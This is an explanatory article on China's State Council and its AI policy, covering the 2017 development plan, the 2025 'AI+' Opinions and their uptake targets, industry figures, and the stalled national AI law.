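# China's State Council and AI policy from Li Keqiang to Li Qiang

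## What is the State Council, and what did it plan for AI in 2017?

The State Council (国务院) is China's central government. The premier leads it, and its other members are the vice-premiers, the state councillors (who rank beside the vice-premiers), the ministers, the governor of the central bank, the auditor-general and a secretary-general. Under the constitution, it is the executive arm of the National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, which meets in full every March. The State Council has issued two main documents on artificial intelligence: the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017 (the 2017 Plan), under Premier Li Keqiang, and the "AI+" Opinions of August 2025, under Premier Li Qiang. Its yearly legislative plans have dealt with a national AI law since 2023, but the government has not published an official draft.

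### Premiers and vice-premiers

Li Keqiang was premier for ten years and had two sets of deputies. Li Qiang took over in March 2023.

| Premier | Years | Vice-premiers |
|---|---|---|
| Li Keqiang | 2013–2018 | Zhang Gaoli, Liu Yandong, Wang Yang, Ma Kai |
| Li Keqiang | 2018–2023 | Han Zheng, Sun Chunlan, Hu Chunhua, Liu He |
| Li Qiang | since 2023 | Ding Xuexiang, He Lifeng, Zhang Guoqing, Liu Guozhong |

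Each vice-premier oversees a group of subjects. Science went to Liu Yandong in 2013, to Liu He in 2018 and to Ding Xuexiang in 2023, so Liu Yandong held the portfolio when the State Council issued the 2017 Plan. When she died in October 2026, an official statement praised her leadership in education, science and technology (蔺, 2026, *Former vice-premier Liu Yandong dies at 81*). Ding now speaks for the government on science policy, for instance to the national academies (Xinhua, 2026, *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance*), and meets foreign visitors who want to discuss AI. But AI now spans more than one portfolio. Zhang Guoqing handles its use in factories, and He Lifeng handles its funding and computing power (see Xinhua, 2026, *Chinese vice premier stresses integration of sci-tech and industrial innovation*).

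The top leadership of China's State Council did not change in 2026. Its leaders' page in May 2026 still listed the four vice-premiers whom the NPC had approved in 2023, and in November Xinhua, the state news agency, still used the title for Liu Guozhong, the lowest-ranked of them, in *Chinese vice premier urges steadily advancing rural revitalization* (2026). The number of state councillors has fallen from the five listed in the Straits Times' *China reshuffles Cabinet, appoints new vice-premiers but keeps central bank chief* (2023) to three, because the legislature removed Qin Gang and Li Shangfu in October 2023.

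More posts changed hands one level down, among the officials who run AI policy from week to week. In June 2026 the State Council appointed Zhang Guangjun as a vice-minister of science and Yue Xiuhu as a deputy head of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the planning ministry), according to Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026). A September Xinhua notice with the same title reported the appointment of Yu Xiaohui as a vice-minister for industry and of a new deputy director at the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator.

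### What the State Council can decide

The State Council's documents differ in legal force. Plans and opinions, such as the 2017 Plan and the AI+ Opinions, direct officials. Ministries and provinces have to act on them, and their superiors judge them by the results, but these documents don't legally bind companies, and no court will fine anyone for missing their targets. An administrative regulation (行政法规) binds everyone, including companies and citizens, and the premier signs the order that brings it into force. Li Qiang signed one on network data in September 2024, with a clause on how providers of generative AI must protect their training data.

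Some matters, such as defining crimes and depriving people of their liberty, require a statute. For these, the State Council can only draft a bill and send it to the NPC Standing Committee, the permanent body that passes most national laws between the NPC's yearly sessions. A single AI law would follow the same process. Ministries and regulators also make lower-level rules, which account for much of China's AI regulation so far, including the 2023 measures on generative AI.

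The State Council quickly assigns policy work to government departments. Li Qiang read his annual work report to the NPC on March 5, 2026. Eight days later he chaired the meeting that divided the year's tasks among departments, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026).

### The Party above it

The Communist Party sets the direction, partly through people who also lead the State Council. Li Qiang and Ding Xuexiang both sit on the Party's seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, where Li ranks second to Xi Jinping. In his *Report on the Work of the Government* (2026), Li credited the Party's Central Committee with the blueprint for the next five years. Xinhua's *张国清在江苏调研时强调 大力发展先进制造业 培育壮大专精特新企业* (2026) reports that when Zhang Guoqing toured factories in Jiangsu in November, he told officials to carry out the decisions of the Party centre and the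 State Council, naming the Party first.

Since 2023 the Party has made this arrangement more formal. The 2017 Plan had put a government leading group for science reform, headed by Liu Yandong, in charge of coordination. In March 2023 the Party leadership abolished that group and several others and created the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body with the science ministry as its office. A year later the NPC revised the State Council Organic Law for the first time since 1982, adding a requirement that the State Council uphold the Party's leadership and carry out the Central Committee's decisions.

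Many scholars of Chinese politics conclude that the State Council has gone from making policy to carrying it out. There is much truth in this, but the contrast with earlier years is easy to exaggerate. The 2017 Plan predates both changes, yet it opens by citing the requirements of the Central Committee first and the State Council second. Someone also still has to turn Party slogans into numerical targets and deadlines, and for AI the State Council and its ministries have done that both before and after 2023.

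### One word for safety and security

Chinese policy documents use one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from enemies), so English translations differ. One chapter of the 2017 Plan covers the supervision and assessment of AI *anquan*. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four China specialists, uses "security" in the chapter's heading. Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), a report on the press briefing about the plan, describes the same measures as "safety supervision and assessment".

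The choice of translation still matters. Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) reports that Xi asked for AI that is "secure and controllable". In 2017, DigiChina's translators had used "safe, reliable, and controllable" for a similar phrase. An English reader could conclude that officials had shifted their focus from preventing accidents to national defence. The Chinese word alone doesn't support that conclusion, so one has to look at what the officials propose to do.

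### The 2017 Plan

The State Council released the plan on July 20, 2017, as Document [2017] No. 35. The Ministry of Science and Technology led the drafting, working with other ministries and the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist at the academy, had been urging a national programme called "AI 2.0". Two of the ministry's vice-ministers, Wang Zhigang and Li Meng, presented the plan. According to Xinhua, Li Meng said that China did not mean to challenge the international status of certain countries, but the plan calls for China to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030.

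The 2017 Plan was China's first national plan for AI as a whole, though not its first AI policy. A year earlier, ministries had written a three-year AI programme to carry out the State Council's 2015 opinions on "Internet+", a campaign to bring the internet into every industry. The *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, as translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), emphasises products such as smart homes, cars, drones, wearables and robots. The 2017 Plan covers a longer period, includes far more basic research and sets a timetable.

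| | By 2020 | By 2025 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General aim | Keep pace with the advanced countries | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | Lead the world in theory, technology and applications |
| Core AI industry, yuan | Over 150 billion | Over 400 billion | Over 1 trillion |
| Related industries, yuan | Over 1 trillion | Over 5 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Law and ethics | First ethical norms, policies and regulations, in some areas | First system of laws, regulations, ethical norms and policies | A more complete system of the same |
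| *Anquan* | No separate goal | Ability to assess and control AI risks | No separate goal |

The plan's tasks fall into six groups. The longest covers research, from machine learning theory to chips, and includes training and recruiting specialists. The other five cover a "smart economy" (AI industries, and AI in farming and manufacturing), public services and policing, cooperation between the civilian and military sectors, networks and supercomputers, and a set of large state research projects. The plan's basic principles relied heavily on market forces. Companies would lead in choosing technical approaches and setting product standards, while the government would handle planning, policy support, regulation and ethical rules.

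The plan covered risk at length, though accounts of it tend to stop at the yuan targets. It called for research on civil and criminal liability for harm done by AI systems, and for a way to trace who was responsible. Self-driving vehicles and service robots were to get safety rules first, because they were closest to the market. Under a two-level system of supervision, designers would be accountable for what they built and regulators would monitor how others applied it, so that oversight extended from the algorithm to the finished product. The plan also called for early-warning mechanisms, test methods, a platform for testing AI across fields, certification, and heavier penalties for data abuse and privacy breaches.

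The 2017 plan names employment as the near-term concern and social ethics as the long-term one. It barely addresses the possibility that people might lose control of a very capable system, apart from repeating the word "controllable" and listing "robot alienation", an odd phrase, as a subject for international study. The research chapter treats human-machine systems whose learning approaches or exceeds human intelligence simply as a goal.

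Some of this happened on schedule. An expert committee under the science ministry published principles for AI governance in 2019 and a code of ethics in 2021. The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies then made binding rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. Whether these amount to the "initial establishment" of laws and regulations that the State Council promised for 2025 depends on how strictly one reads "laws", since China has many AI regulations but no general AI statute.

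### Who was to carry it out

The science ministry had the main responsibility under the leading group, and an AI Plan Implementation Office inside the ministry was to run daily work. A separate committee of experts would advise on strategy. The office started in November 2017 with members from 15 government bodies. One of its first acts was to assign private companies to build national open platforms: Baidu for self-driving, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech.

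Other ministries turned the plan into their own programmes. The industry ministry had one ready by December 2017, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) gives in English, and it is much more specific than the plan itself. By 2020, Chinese speech recognition was to be 96 percent accurate, translation between Chinese and English more than 85 percent accurate, and face recognition was to identify the right person more than 90 percent of the time in difficult scenes. An engineer can check whether these targets were met, but could hardly do so for the plan's goal of "important progress" in swarm intelligence.

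### Did China meet the targets?

To meet the plan's targets, the core AI industry had to grow by about 22 percent a year, from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 400 billion in 2025, and then by about 20 percent a year to reach 1 trillion in 2030. Reported growth was much faster. Li Lecheng, the industry minister, put the core industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan for 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the 2025 target and above the 2030 target.

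The official figures for the size of China's AI industry do not form one series. In Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020), a vice-minister of industry put the core industry at 51 billion yuan at the end of 2019, which would have put the 2020 target out of reach. The ministry's own research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), valued the "AI industry" of 2020 at about 43.4 billion dollars, or roughly 300 billion yuan, according to Ukranews' *China's AI industry scale exceeds 40 bln USD in 2020*. A sixfold rise in one year is implausible, so the two figures must count different things. By February 2023, a ministry official put the core industry at over 500 billion yuan, according to Xinhua. CAICT's figure for 2024 was over 900 billion, according to the Hangzhou government's *China's core AI industry poised to surpass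 1 tln yuan this year* (2025).

There is no sign that the figure of 1.2 trillion yuan for 2025 is based on the 2017 definition. The plan separated a core industry from the related industries whose growth it drives, but gave no rule for telling them apart. CAICT's breakdown for 2025, in Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026), assigns 55 percent to applications, 38 percent to foundational infrastructure and 7 percent to models and frameworks.

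If all the applications are counted as "related" industries, 45 percent of the 1.2 trillion yuan remains, or 540 billion yuan. This still beats the 2025 target by about a third, but it is little more than half of the 2030 target. Excluding all the applications is probably too strict, since the 2017 plan listed robots and self-driving vehicles among the new AI industries. So China has most likely met the 2025 goal, and whether it has already met the 2030 goal depends on which applications are counted. CAICT has meanwhile led the drafting of two industry standards, to define the AI sector and to identify AI companies, which suggests that there was no single shared definition before.

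Local figures add to the confusion. The Shanghai government claimed an AI industry of over 550 billion yuan for 2025 in *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026). That leaves about 650 billion of the national total for the rest of the country, including Beijing, Shenzhen and Hangzhou. The Beijing government is aiming for more than 550 billion in 2026, according to *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026). The cities are almost certainly counting more generously than CAICT.

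### What the plan caused

The plan did not necessarily cause the growth that followed it. DigiChina's translators called the document "aspirational" when it came out. Matt Sheehan, an American analyst of Chinese technology policy, argued in 2018 that it worked less as a set of commands than as a signal to ambitious local officials, who then competed to spend money on AI.

Shanghai fits that description well. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization records that the city issued its own opinions on carrying out the plan, set up a leading group and an expert advisory committee like those in the capital, and started an AI investment fund. According to the Shanghai government, Xuhui district, home to about a fifth of the city's core AI companies, had put more than 900 million yuan of technology support into AI-related fields by the end of 2020. This is good evidence that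 the plan prompted officials to act, but much weaker evidence that the money produced the companies, since a district that already has AI companies is also the most likely to fund them.

Investors were putting in much larger sums. The consultancy Deloitte (2021) counted 174.8 billion yuan of investment and financing in Chinese AI in 2020, up 73.8 percent from the year before. Not all of it was strictly private, because city funds like Shanghai's also invest, and fund managers may take a State Council plan as a promise of government support. Inspur's *2019 2020中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告* argues roughly that policy support brought in the technology giants and then the capital. Inspur sells AI servers, so it has good reason to praise the policy. The report also dates the start of China's AI industry to 2016, the year before the plan.

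The 2017 plan stated that China already led the world in speech and image recognition, fields in which companies such as iFlytek and SenseTime had become known without a national plan. It did not single out natural language processing, the field that gave rise to chatbots, and listed it last of eight key technologies, after virtual reality and swarm intelligence. By CAICT's count, models and frameworks were the fastest-growing part of the industry in 2025, up 189 percent. DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese model developers, grew out of a private hedge fund.

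## What do the 2025 AI+ Opinions require, and how are they being carried out?

By 2025 Chinese companies had built competitive AI models, and the State Council turned to getting the rest of the country to use them. Its main document for this is the AI+ Opinions, Document [2025] No. 11. "AI+" (人工智能+) means adding AI to an existing activity, such as farming, teaching or customs paperwork. The Opinions set a goal of over 70 percent uptake of new intelligent devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) by 2027, and over 90 percent by 2030. They don't define uptake, and officials have since given figures that measure several different things.

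### From slogan to document

"AI+" takes its name from "Internet+", the campaign that Li Keqiang's government launched in 2015. AI was the eleventh item in that campaign's policy paper, according to Geopolitechs' analysis *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy*. Li Qiang used "AI+" in the premier's annual work report in March 2024, the term's first appearance there according to a study by China Media Group and Alibaba Cloud, and again a year later. A State Council executive meeting approved the Opinions on July 31, 2025. They are dated August 21, and the government published them on August 26.

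### What the text asks for

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025, translated by CSET) first lists six fields in which officials are to spread AI.

| Field | Examples of what officials are to promote |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Scientific models and datasets; AI in biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G; research on how AI affects human judgement |
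| Industry | AI at every stage from design to customer service; farm drones and robots; agents in finance, law, transport and trade |
| Consumption | Connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, wearables; apps for efficiency and companionship |
| Daily life | Virtual teachers, assisted diagnosis, care for the elderly, AI skills training for workers |
| Governance | Government services, public tenders, policing, disaster warnings, pollution monitoring |
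| Global cooperation | Open-source technology, help for developing countries, AI governance through the United Nations |

The Opinions then list eight supporting capacities: models, data, computing power, conditions for developing applications, open-source software, skilled people, policy and law, and *anquan*. Some items are specific. Universities should consider counting open-source contributions towards students' course credits, and companies should use shares and stock options to keep their AI staff. Officials are to adapt copyright rules to AI and try out ways of paying those who supply data. But most of the verbs are soft, such as "explore", "encourage" and "promote", and the text specifies no sum of money.

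Unlike the 2017 Plan, the Opinions set no yuan target and no date for overtaking other countries. Their only stated goal for 2035 is for China to have entered a new stage of the "intelligent economy and smart society". Research, the longest part of the 2017 Plan, is now one of six fields. The State Council also moved responsibility for coordination from the science ministry to the NDRC, which is used to working with industries and provinces.

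The Opinions put more weight on applications than the 2017 Plan did, but the Plan also covered applications, and the Opinions still call for work on basic theory, AI chips and very large computing clusters. The draft five-year plan for 2026–2030 also includes exploring paths to artificial general intelligence, according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026).

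### What does "uptake" measure?

The Chinese text uses the same term, 应用普及率, for the 2027 and 2030 targets, although CSET's translation has "penetration rate" for the first and "adoption rate" for the second. The list of things to count is open-ended, because "intelligent terminals and agents" is followed by 等 ("and so on"). The text doesn't specify whether the percentage is a share of people, devices or businesses, and officials do not seem to have clarified this since.

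Geopolitechs took the 70 percent target to mean that AI would become a daily necessity for over 70 percent of the population. China had about 250 million users of generative AI at the end of 2024, or one person in 5.6, according to the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025). A People's Daily Online headline from September 2026 gives a figure above 700 million, about half the population. China would need nearly 300 million more users to pass 70 percent.

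The measure could also be a share of devices. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said in July 2026 that AI phones and computers would probably outsell ordinary ones for the first time in 2026. *我国人工智能相关产业今年增速将超30%*, a state television report (Zhu and Zhang 2026), also quotes Wang as saying that office agents get over 20 million visits a month. That is few for a country of 1.4 billion people, especially as one user can make many visits. If agents alone had to reach 70 percent, the 2027 goal would be a long way off.

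For businesses, the NDRC's figure is already above the goal. Wang said in July that AI's overall penetration rate in "key industries" had passed 80 percent, and Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) gave the same figure on December 1. Neither report lists the key industries or explains what counts as use, so a company whose accountants consult a chatbot might count as much as one that runs its production line with AI.

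Chongqing, a municipality of over 30 million people, shows how officials handle such a target. In December 2025, the city's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025) went beyond the national goal, promising uptake of over 70 percent by 2026 and over 80 percent by 2027. Seven months later, the Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) adopted the national goal of 90 percent for 2030. Its table of indicators has a column for 2025 levels, but the entry for uptake is a dash, so the city had promised over 70 percent within about a year without publishing a starting point. The plan says the city will set up a system to monitor key AI indicators in line with national arrangements, which suggests that it didn't have one yet.

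Chongqing also classes the uptake goal as "expected" rather than binding. Only two of its thirteen indicators are binding. One caps illegal information at 5 percent of training data, and the other requires at least 90 percent of model output to pass inspection.

### What the Opinions say about safety

The item on *anquan* is a single paragraph near the end. It lists three flaws in AI models as sources of risk: their "black box" character (people can't fully explain why a model gives a particular answer), hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and algorithmic bias. Officials are to assess risks in advance, monitor the technology, issue warnings and prepare emergency responses, with the aim of making AI applications "compliant, transparent, and trustworthy".

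The Opinions call for "inclusive and prudent" supervision, a stock phrase in Chinese policy for giving new businesses room before regulating them heavily. They also call for tiered supervision, with different rules for different uses, but don't describe the tiers. According to a summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, an official analysis predicts stricter regulation in high-risk areas such as finance and self-driving, and more research support in healthcare and elderly care.

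The item on policy and law calls for better AI laws, regulations and ethical codes, and for progress on "legislative work related to the healthy development of AI", but it doesn't require a single AI law. It also calls for officials to "optimize" security assessment and filing. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, many companies that offer these services to the public must assess their models and file details with the Cyberspace Administration. "Optimize" could mean harder tests or less paperwork. The text doesn't specify which, but less paperwork seems more likely because the document was written to speed up the use of AI.

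In the part on daily life, the Opinions direct officials to assess the risks to employment, steer innovation towards fields that create jobs, and use AI agents where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous. The passage on global governance calls for AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", but the Opinions don't mention people losing control of a very capable system or criminals using one to make weapons.

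Documents from lower levels of government can be more concrete. Chongqing's plan calls for strict entry rules in high-risk settings and lighter regulation in low-risk ones. It also proposes limits on what highly autonomous agents may do, and a "circuit breaker" with one-click control as part of the city's cybersecurity system. These measures are still plans, but they are specific enough for an engineer to build from.

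### From the State Council to the ministries

The effect of the Opinions depends on how ministries and provinces carry them out. The National Development and Reform Commission and the National Energy Administration acted first, with *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025). In December 2025, the industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other bodies completed the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). The education ministry and four partners followed in April 2026 with the *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026). All three documents cite the Opinions as a basis.

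| Sector | Year | Main goals |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2027 | At least 5 specialised models in deep use, at least 10 demonstration projects, 100 use cases explored, 100 technical standards |
| Manufacturing | 2027 | 3 to 5 general-purpose models in deep use, 1,000 industrial agents, 100 datasets, 500 use cases |
| Education | 2030 | AI education at every stage of schooling, AI literacy for the whole population (no figures) |

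Manufacturing is the clearest example of this process. The Opinions call for AI in "all phases, including design, pilot testing, production, service, and operation", and MIIT's document gives each phase a paragraph, in the same order. In design, companies are to use AI for drawings, code and drug research. In pilot testing, they are to replace some physical trials with simulations. In production, they are to use cameras to find defects and software to predict machine failures. In service, they are to use AI for chatbots and personalized recommendations, and in operation, for order processing, sales forecasts and inventory alerts.

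MIIT then directs large state-owned enterprises to go first and open their operations to AI developers. Teams of experts will visit industrial parks, and the ministry encourages local governments to give companies "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers" to cut their costs. According to Wang, state-owned enterprises had opened more than 1,000 use cases to AI by July 2026. MIIT also makes the Opinions' general phrase about tiered supervision a little more specific. It wants a tiered system for agents and is to explore ways of registering them, checking their identity and controlling what they can access.

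MIIT's headline targets measure output rather than uptake. Developers could deliver 1,000 agents and officials could certify 500 use cases while most factories used none of them. Meeting every target would therefore be little evidence of progress toward the 70 percent goal. The accuracy targets that MIIT set in 2017 at least tested how well the technology worked.

Two sentences on new ways of teaching in the Opinions grew into a programme for the whole school system. AI is to become a basic course at universities and part of the examination for new teachers. Schools are to use AI for marking, supervising exams and analysing what happens in classrooms.

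### How Li Qiang's government steered the work in 2026

On February 11 Li Qiang led a State Council study session on AI. Zhou Bowen, head of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gave the briefing, and vice-premiers Ding Xuexiang and Zhang Guoqing took part. Li called for large-scale commercial use of AI and better coordination of data, computing power and electricity, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026). He also asked for improvements to laws, application standards and ethical guidelines.

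The March 5 work report promised to expand AI+ and speed up the use of intelligent devices and agents. *China's digital push accelerates* (Li Jiaying, 2026) notes that it was the first work report to mention agents, and *Smart economy gateway to immense potential* (Ma, 2026) says it was also the first to set the goal of a "smart economy". The 2017 Plan, however, already had a group of tasks under that heading.

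Two executive meetings followed. On June 29 the State Council heard a briefing on AI development in general. Xinhua's summary starts with key technologies, very large computing clusters, talent and funding, then turns to faster commercial use. It covers safety in half a sentence about upholding "the bottom line of AI security". On October 16 the State Council heard a progress report on AI+ itself. According to Xinhua, the meeting called for practical use to drive technical innovation, a better match between what AI developers supply and what industries need, measures tailored to each industry, and stronger risk assessment.

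The October meeting therefore moved the emphasis from building capacity to applying AI in particular industries, and it named a method for safety where the June meeting had offered only a slogan. The Opinions had already called for sector-specific measures and advance risk assessment, so this was not a new policy. The two meetings also had different agendas, and the official summaries run to only a few hundred words and leave out most of the discussion.

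The NDRC's news conference on November 3 showed what tailored measures might look like. Wang said the commission would draw up detailed plans for key industries and write a guide classifying the uses of AI, according to the business news outlet Yicai. Mining, work at heights and disaster rescue will come first. That choice follows the Opinions' line about dangerous jobs and is also politically convenient, because few people will object to robots taking over such work.

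### Is the uptake real?

The NDRC gave several figures at the same news conference. China now has more than 56,000 smart factories, according to state broadcaster CCTV's *我国人工智能发展速度及应用规模全球领先* (2026). Over 10,000 of them are "advanced-level" and use AI widely to inspect products, monitor production and diagnose faults, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). People's Daily Online's *中国、AIの発展速度と応用規模で世界をリード* (2026) reports that more than 8,000 local medical institutions send scans to a cloud service that reads them with AI. Agents can now review contracts, file customs and tax declarations and assess insurance claims.

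These numbers represent a small share of China's factories and clinics. China has about half a million industrial companies large enough to be tracked in official statistics, so at most about one in nine has a smart factory. It also has about a million local clinics and health centres, and 8,000 is less than 1 percent of them. The claim of over 80 percent in key industries can still be true if "key industries" covers a narrow group or if very light use counts, but it can't mean that four in five Chinese factories run on AI.

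Some of the doubts come from the State Council's own think tank, the Development Research Center. Yang Chao, a researcher there, told China Daily that the main obstacles to using AI in manufacturing are factories' need for very reliable systems and good data, the wide differences between their production processes, and the high cost of projects, rather than the models themselves. Yang added that AI's short-term contribution to economic growth will depend on investment in computing infrastructure. If Yang is right, building data centres could raise growth for some time even if few factories use AI.

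Zhu Keli, the founding dean of the China Institute of New Economy, is more optimistic. Zhu told Xinhua that AI+ is spreading through industry sector by sector and is no longer an experiment for a few early companies. But Zhu expects mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics to move first, because the benefits there are easy to measure. Zhu also warned schools, hospitals and government offices against following a fashion and putting concepts ahead of results. Neither Yang nor Zhu offered a rival estimate of uptake.

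The NDRC is addressing the practical obstacles through a network of national pilot bases, which the Opinions called for. Each base gives companies in one industry shared computing power, models and data so they can test an application before paying to install it, and then turns what works into standards. Xinhua counts more than 30 bases. In Jinan, a company from the Inspur group is still building one for industrial software and plans 20 demonstration projects. Shared testing could well reduce the costs and reliability problems that Yang describes. The NDRC has not answered the doubts about its 80 percent figure. To do that, it would need to publish a list of industries and a definition of use.

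## Why does China still have no AI law?

China has no AI law mainly because the officials and legislators who would write it have preferred to regulate AI piece by piece first. The State Council listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, in a category that carries no deadline, and left it out of the next two plans. Officials promised faster progress several times in 2026, most recently on November 3, but by early December the government had not published a draft.

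### How a government bill becomes law

A government bill usually starts as an entry in the State Council's legislative work plan, which the Party leadership approves before its release. The State Council General Office's notice on the 2025 plan (国务院办公厅, 2025) sets out the next steps. A ministry drafts the bill and consults widely. If the draft affects another ministry's duties, the drafters have to negotiate with that ministry. If it creates permits or needs money, they also need consent from the departments in charge of permits or funding. The Ministry of Justice then reviews the text and can send it back. When ministries can't agree, the Ministry of Justice should take the dispute to a higher level so that the bill doesn't stall.

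A State Council executive meeting then approves the bill and sends it to the NPC Standing Committee. The Committee normally discusses a bill at three sessions before voting, and publishes the draft for comment along the way. The State Council sent the Committee 60 bills between 2021 and 2025, or about 12 a year, according to Justice Ministry figures reported by the state broadcaster CCTV.

An AI law would be hard to get through this process because it would affect at least the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the NDRC and the police, and each could object to parts of it.

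### What an entry in a plan commits anyone to

The State Council's plans sort bills into two lists, those "to be submitted" (拟提请) to the Standing Committee and those "prepared for submission" (预备提请). An annex names the ministry responsible for drafting each bill on the first list. Bills on the second list have no named ministry, and nobody promises to finish them that year. Ministries can keep studying projects on neither list.

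Even the higher grade does not set a firm deadline. A revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law was in preparation in 2023 and was due for submission in 2025 and again in 2026. It had reached the Standing Committee by September 2026, according to *今年以来司法部已审查完成37件立法项目* (齐, 2026).

The lower grade is a poor guide to when a bill will pass. Of the 34 bills listed as in preparation in the State Council's 2023 plan, at least seven had become law by the end of March 2026, including the National Parks Law and a revised Foreign Trade Law. The telecommunications law, also on the 2023 list, is still in preparation.

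The Standing Committee has its own yearly plan with similar grades: bills it is already considering, bills due for a first reading, and preparatory projects. It also has a plan for its five-year term, which ends in 2028. That plan sorts projects into three ranked categories, with 130 in the top two, according to NPC Observer (2023), a website that follows the legislature.

### What the four plans say

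The State Council (2023) released its 2023 legislative plan on June 6. Its annex lists the draft AI law (人工智能法草案) 25th among 34 bills in preparation. Two days later, Global Times reported in *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) that the draft would go to the Standing Committee that year. Global Times had misread a preparatory entry, and the committee received no draft.

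The draft AI law was again in preparation in 2024 (Wininger, *China's State Council Releases 2024 Legislative Work Plan*, 2024; Geopolitechs, 2024). The State Council's 2025 and 2026 legislative work plans have only a sentence on AI. *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (China IP Law Update, 2026) gives the 2026 bill lists in English, and an interview in the newspaper Legal Daily quotes the Chinese wording.

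| Plan | Wording on AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | "Draft AI law" | Named bill, in preparation |
| 2024 | "Draft AI law" | Named bill, in preparation |
| 2025 | "Advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI" (推进人工智能健康发展立法工作) | No named bill |
| 2026 | "Speed up comprehensive legislation on the healthy development of AI" (加快推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法) | No named bill |

Some commentators concluded from the 2025 plan that the State Council had dropped the AI law, while Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) said only that it "did not advance on the priority ladder". The Chinese text better supports the first reading. The law is neither among the 16 bills due for submission nor among the 25 in preparation. The plan still covers AI, but in one sentence at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture. The government marked the published text as abridged, so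 it is just possible that the full version has more on AI.

A sentence like this can still lead to a specific bill or regulation. The 2025 plan also called for legislation on investment abroad without naming either one, and a year later the State Council listed a regulation on outward investment and assigned three bodies to draft it. AI legislation did not advance this way in 2026. The 14 bills due for submission and the 28 in preparation do not include an AI law.

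Even so, the 2026 wording is stronger. "Comprehensive" (综合性) suggests one text for the whole field, which the 2025 plan had not promised. But *lifa* (立法, "legislation") can include State Council regulations, so the phrase doesn't guarantee a statute. The same sentence calls for faster work on separate rules for data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, network security, supply chains and important uses of AI. The State Council seems to want both a general text and further piecemeal rules.

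### What the legislature has planned

The NPC Standing Committee showed little sign of progress on an AI law in 2025. NPC delegates have repeatedly proposed one, but the legislature's committees had no meaningful news about it in their reports for that year, according to Changhao Wei's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*.

The Standing Committee released its plan for 2026 (全国人大常委会, 2026) on May 11, the same day the State Council released its own. The Committee's plan lists "the healthy development of AI" last among the preparatory projects, after 22 named laws and three other subject areas. The responsible bodies are to carry out research and drafting, and the Committee will schedule a debate "depending on the circumstances" (视情). The official English summary, Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), leaves out what both plans say about AI.

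The plans would not stop the leadership from moving faster, and it could probably have an AI law within a year if it wanted one. Under its plan, the Committee can add bills that carry out Party decisions on "new quality productive forces", an official term for advanced industry that includes AI. The State Council's 2025 plan allowed the Justice Ministry to organise the drafting of urgent bills that the Party leadership considers important.

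### What officials promised in 2026

On March 9, in *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* (2026), the committee's chairman, Zhao Leji, promised to "strengthen legislative research" on AI. Three days later, the justice minister, He Rong, promised to accelerate that research while guarding against risks and ensuring both development and security, according to Xinhua's *Minister: China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). Research is an early stage of lawmaking, and neither mentioned a draft.

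The State Council's plan in May went further and called for speeding up the legislation itself. Later that month Wu Zeng, a vice-minister of justice, put the word "research" back in, saying the ministry would "speed up research on and advance" (加快研究推进) comprehensive AI legislation, according to CCTV. The Justice Ministry coordinates the drafting of government bills, so its caution carries some weight.

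The NDRC has been more confident. On July 31 its spokesman, Jiang Yi, promised to speed up the legislative process for the AI law. He wanted governance with Chinese characteristics and a response to AI's effects on jobs and the economy, according to *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*, a report by the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報財經新聞. But the NDRC can't send a bill to the legislature by itself.

In September another vice-minister of justice, Li Mingzheng, reported that the ministry had finished reviewing 37 legislative projects since January. Li named only a handful of them, including the finance and road traffic bills, and did not mention AI. This is weak evidence that no AI bill was ready for the State Council, though such a bill would have been an obvious one to announce.

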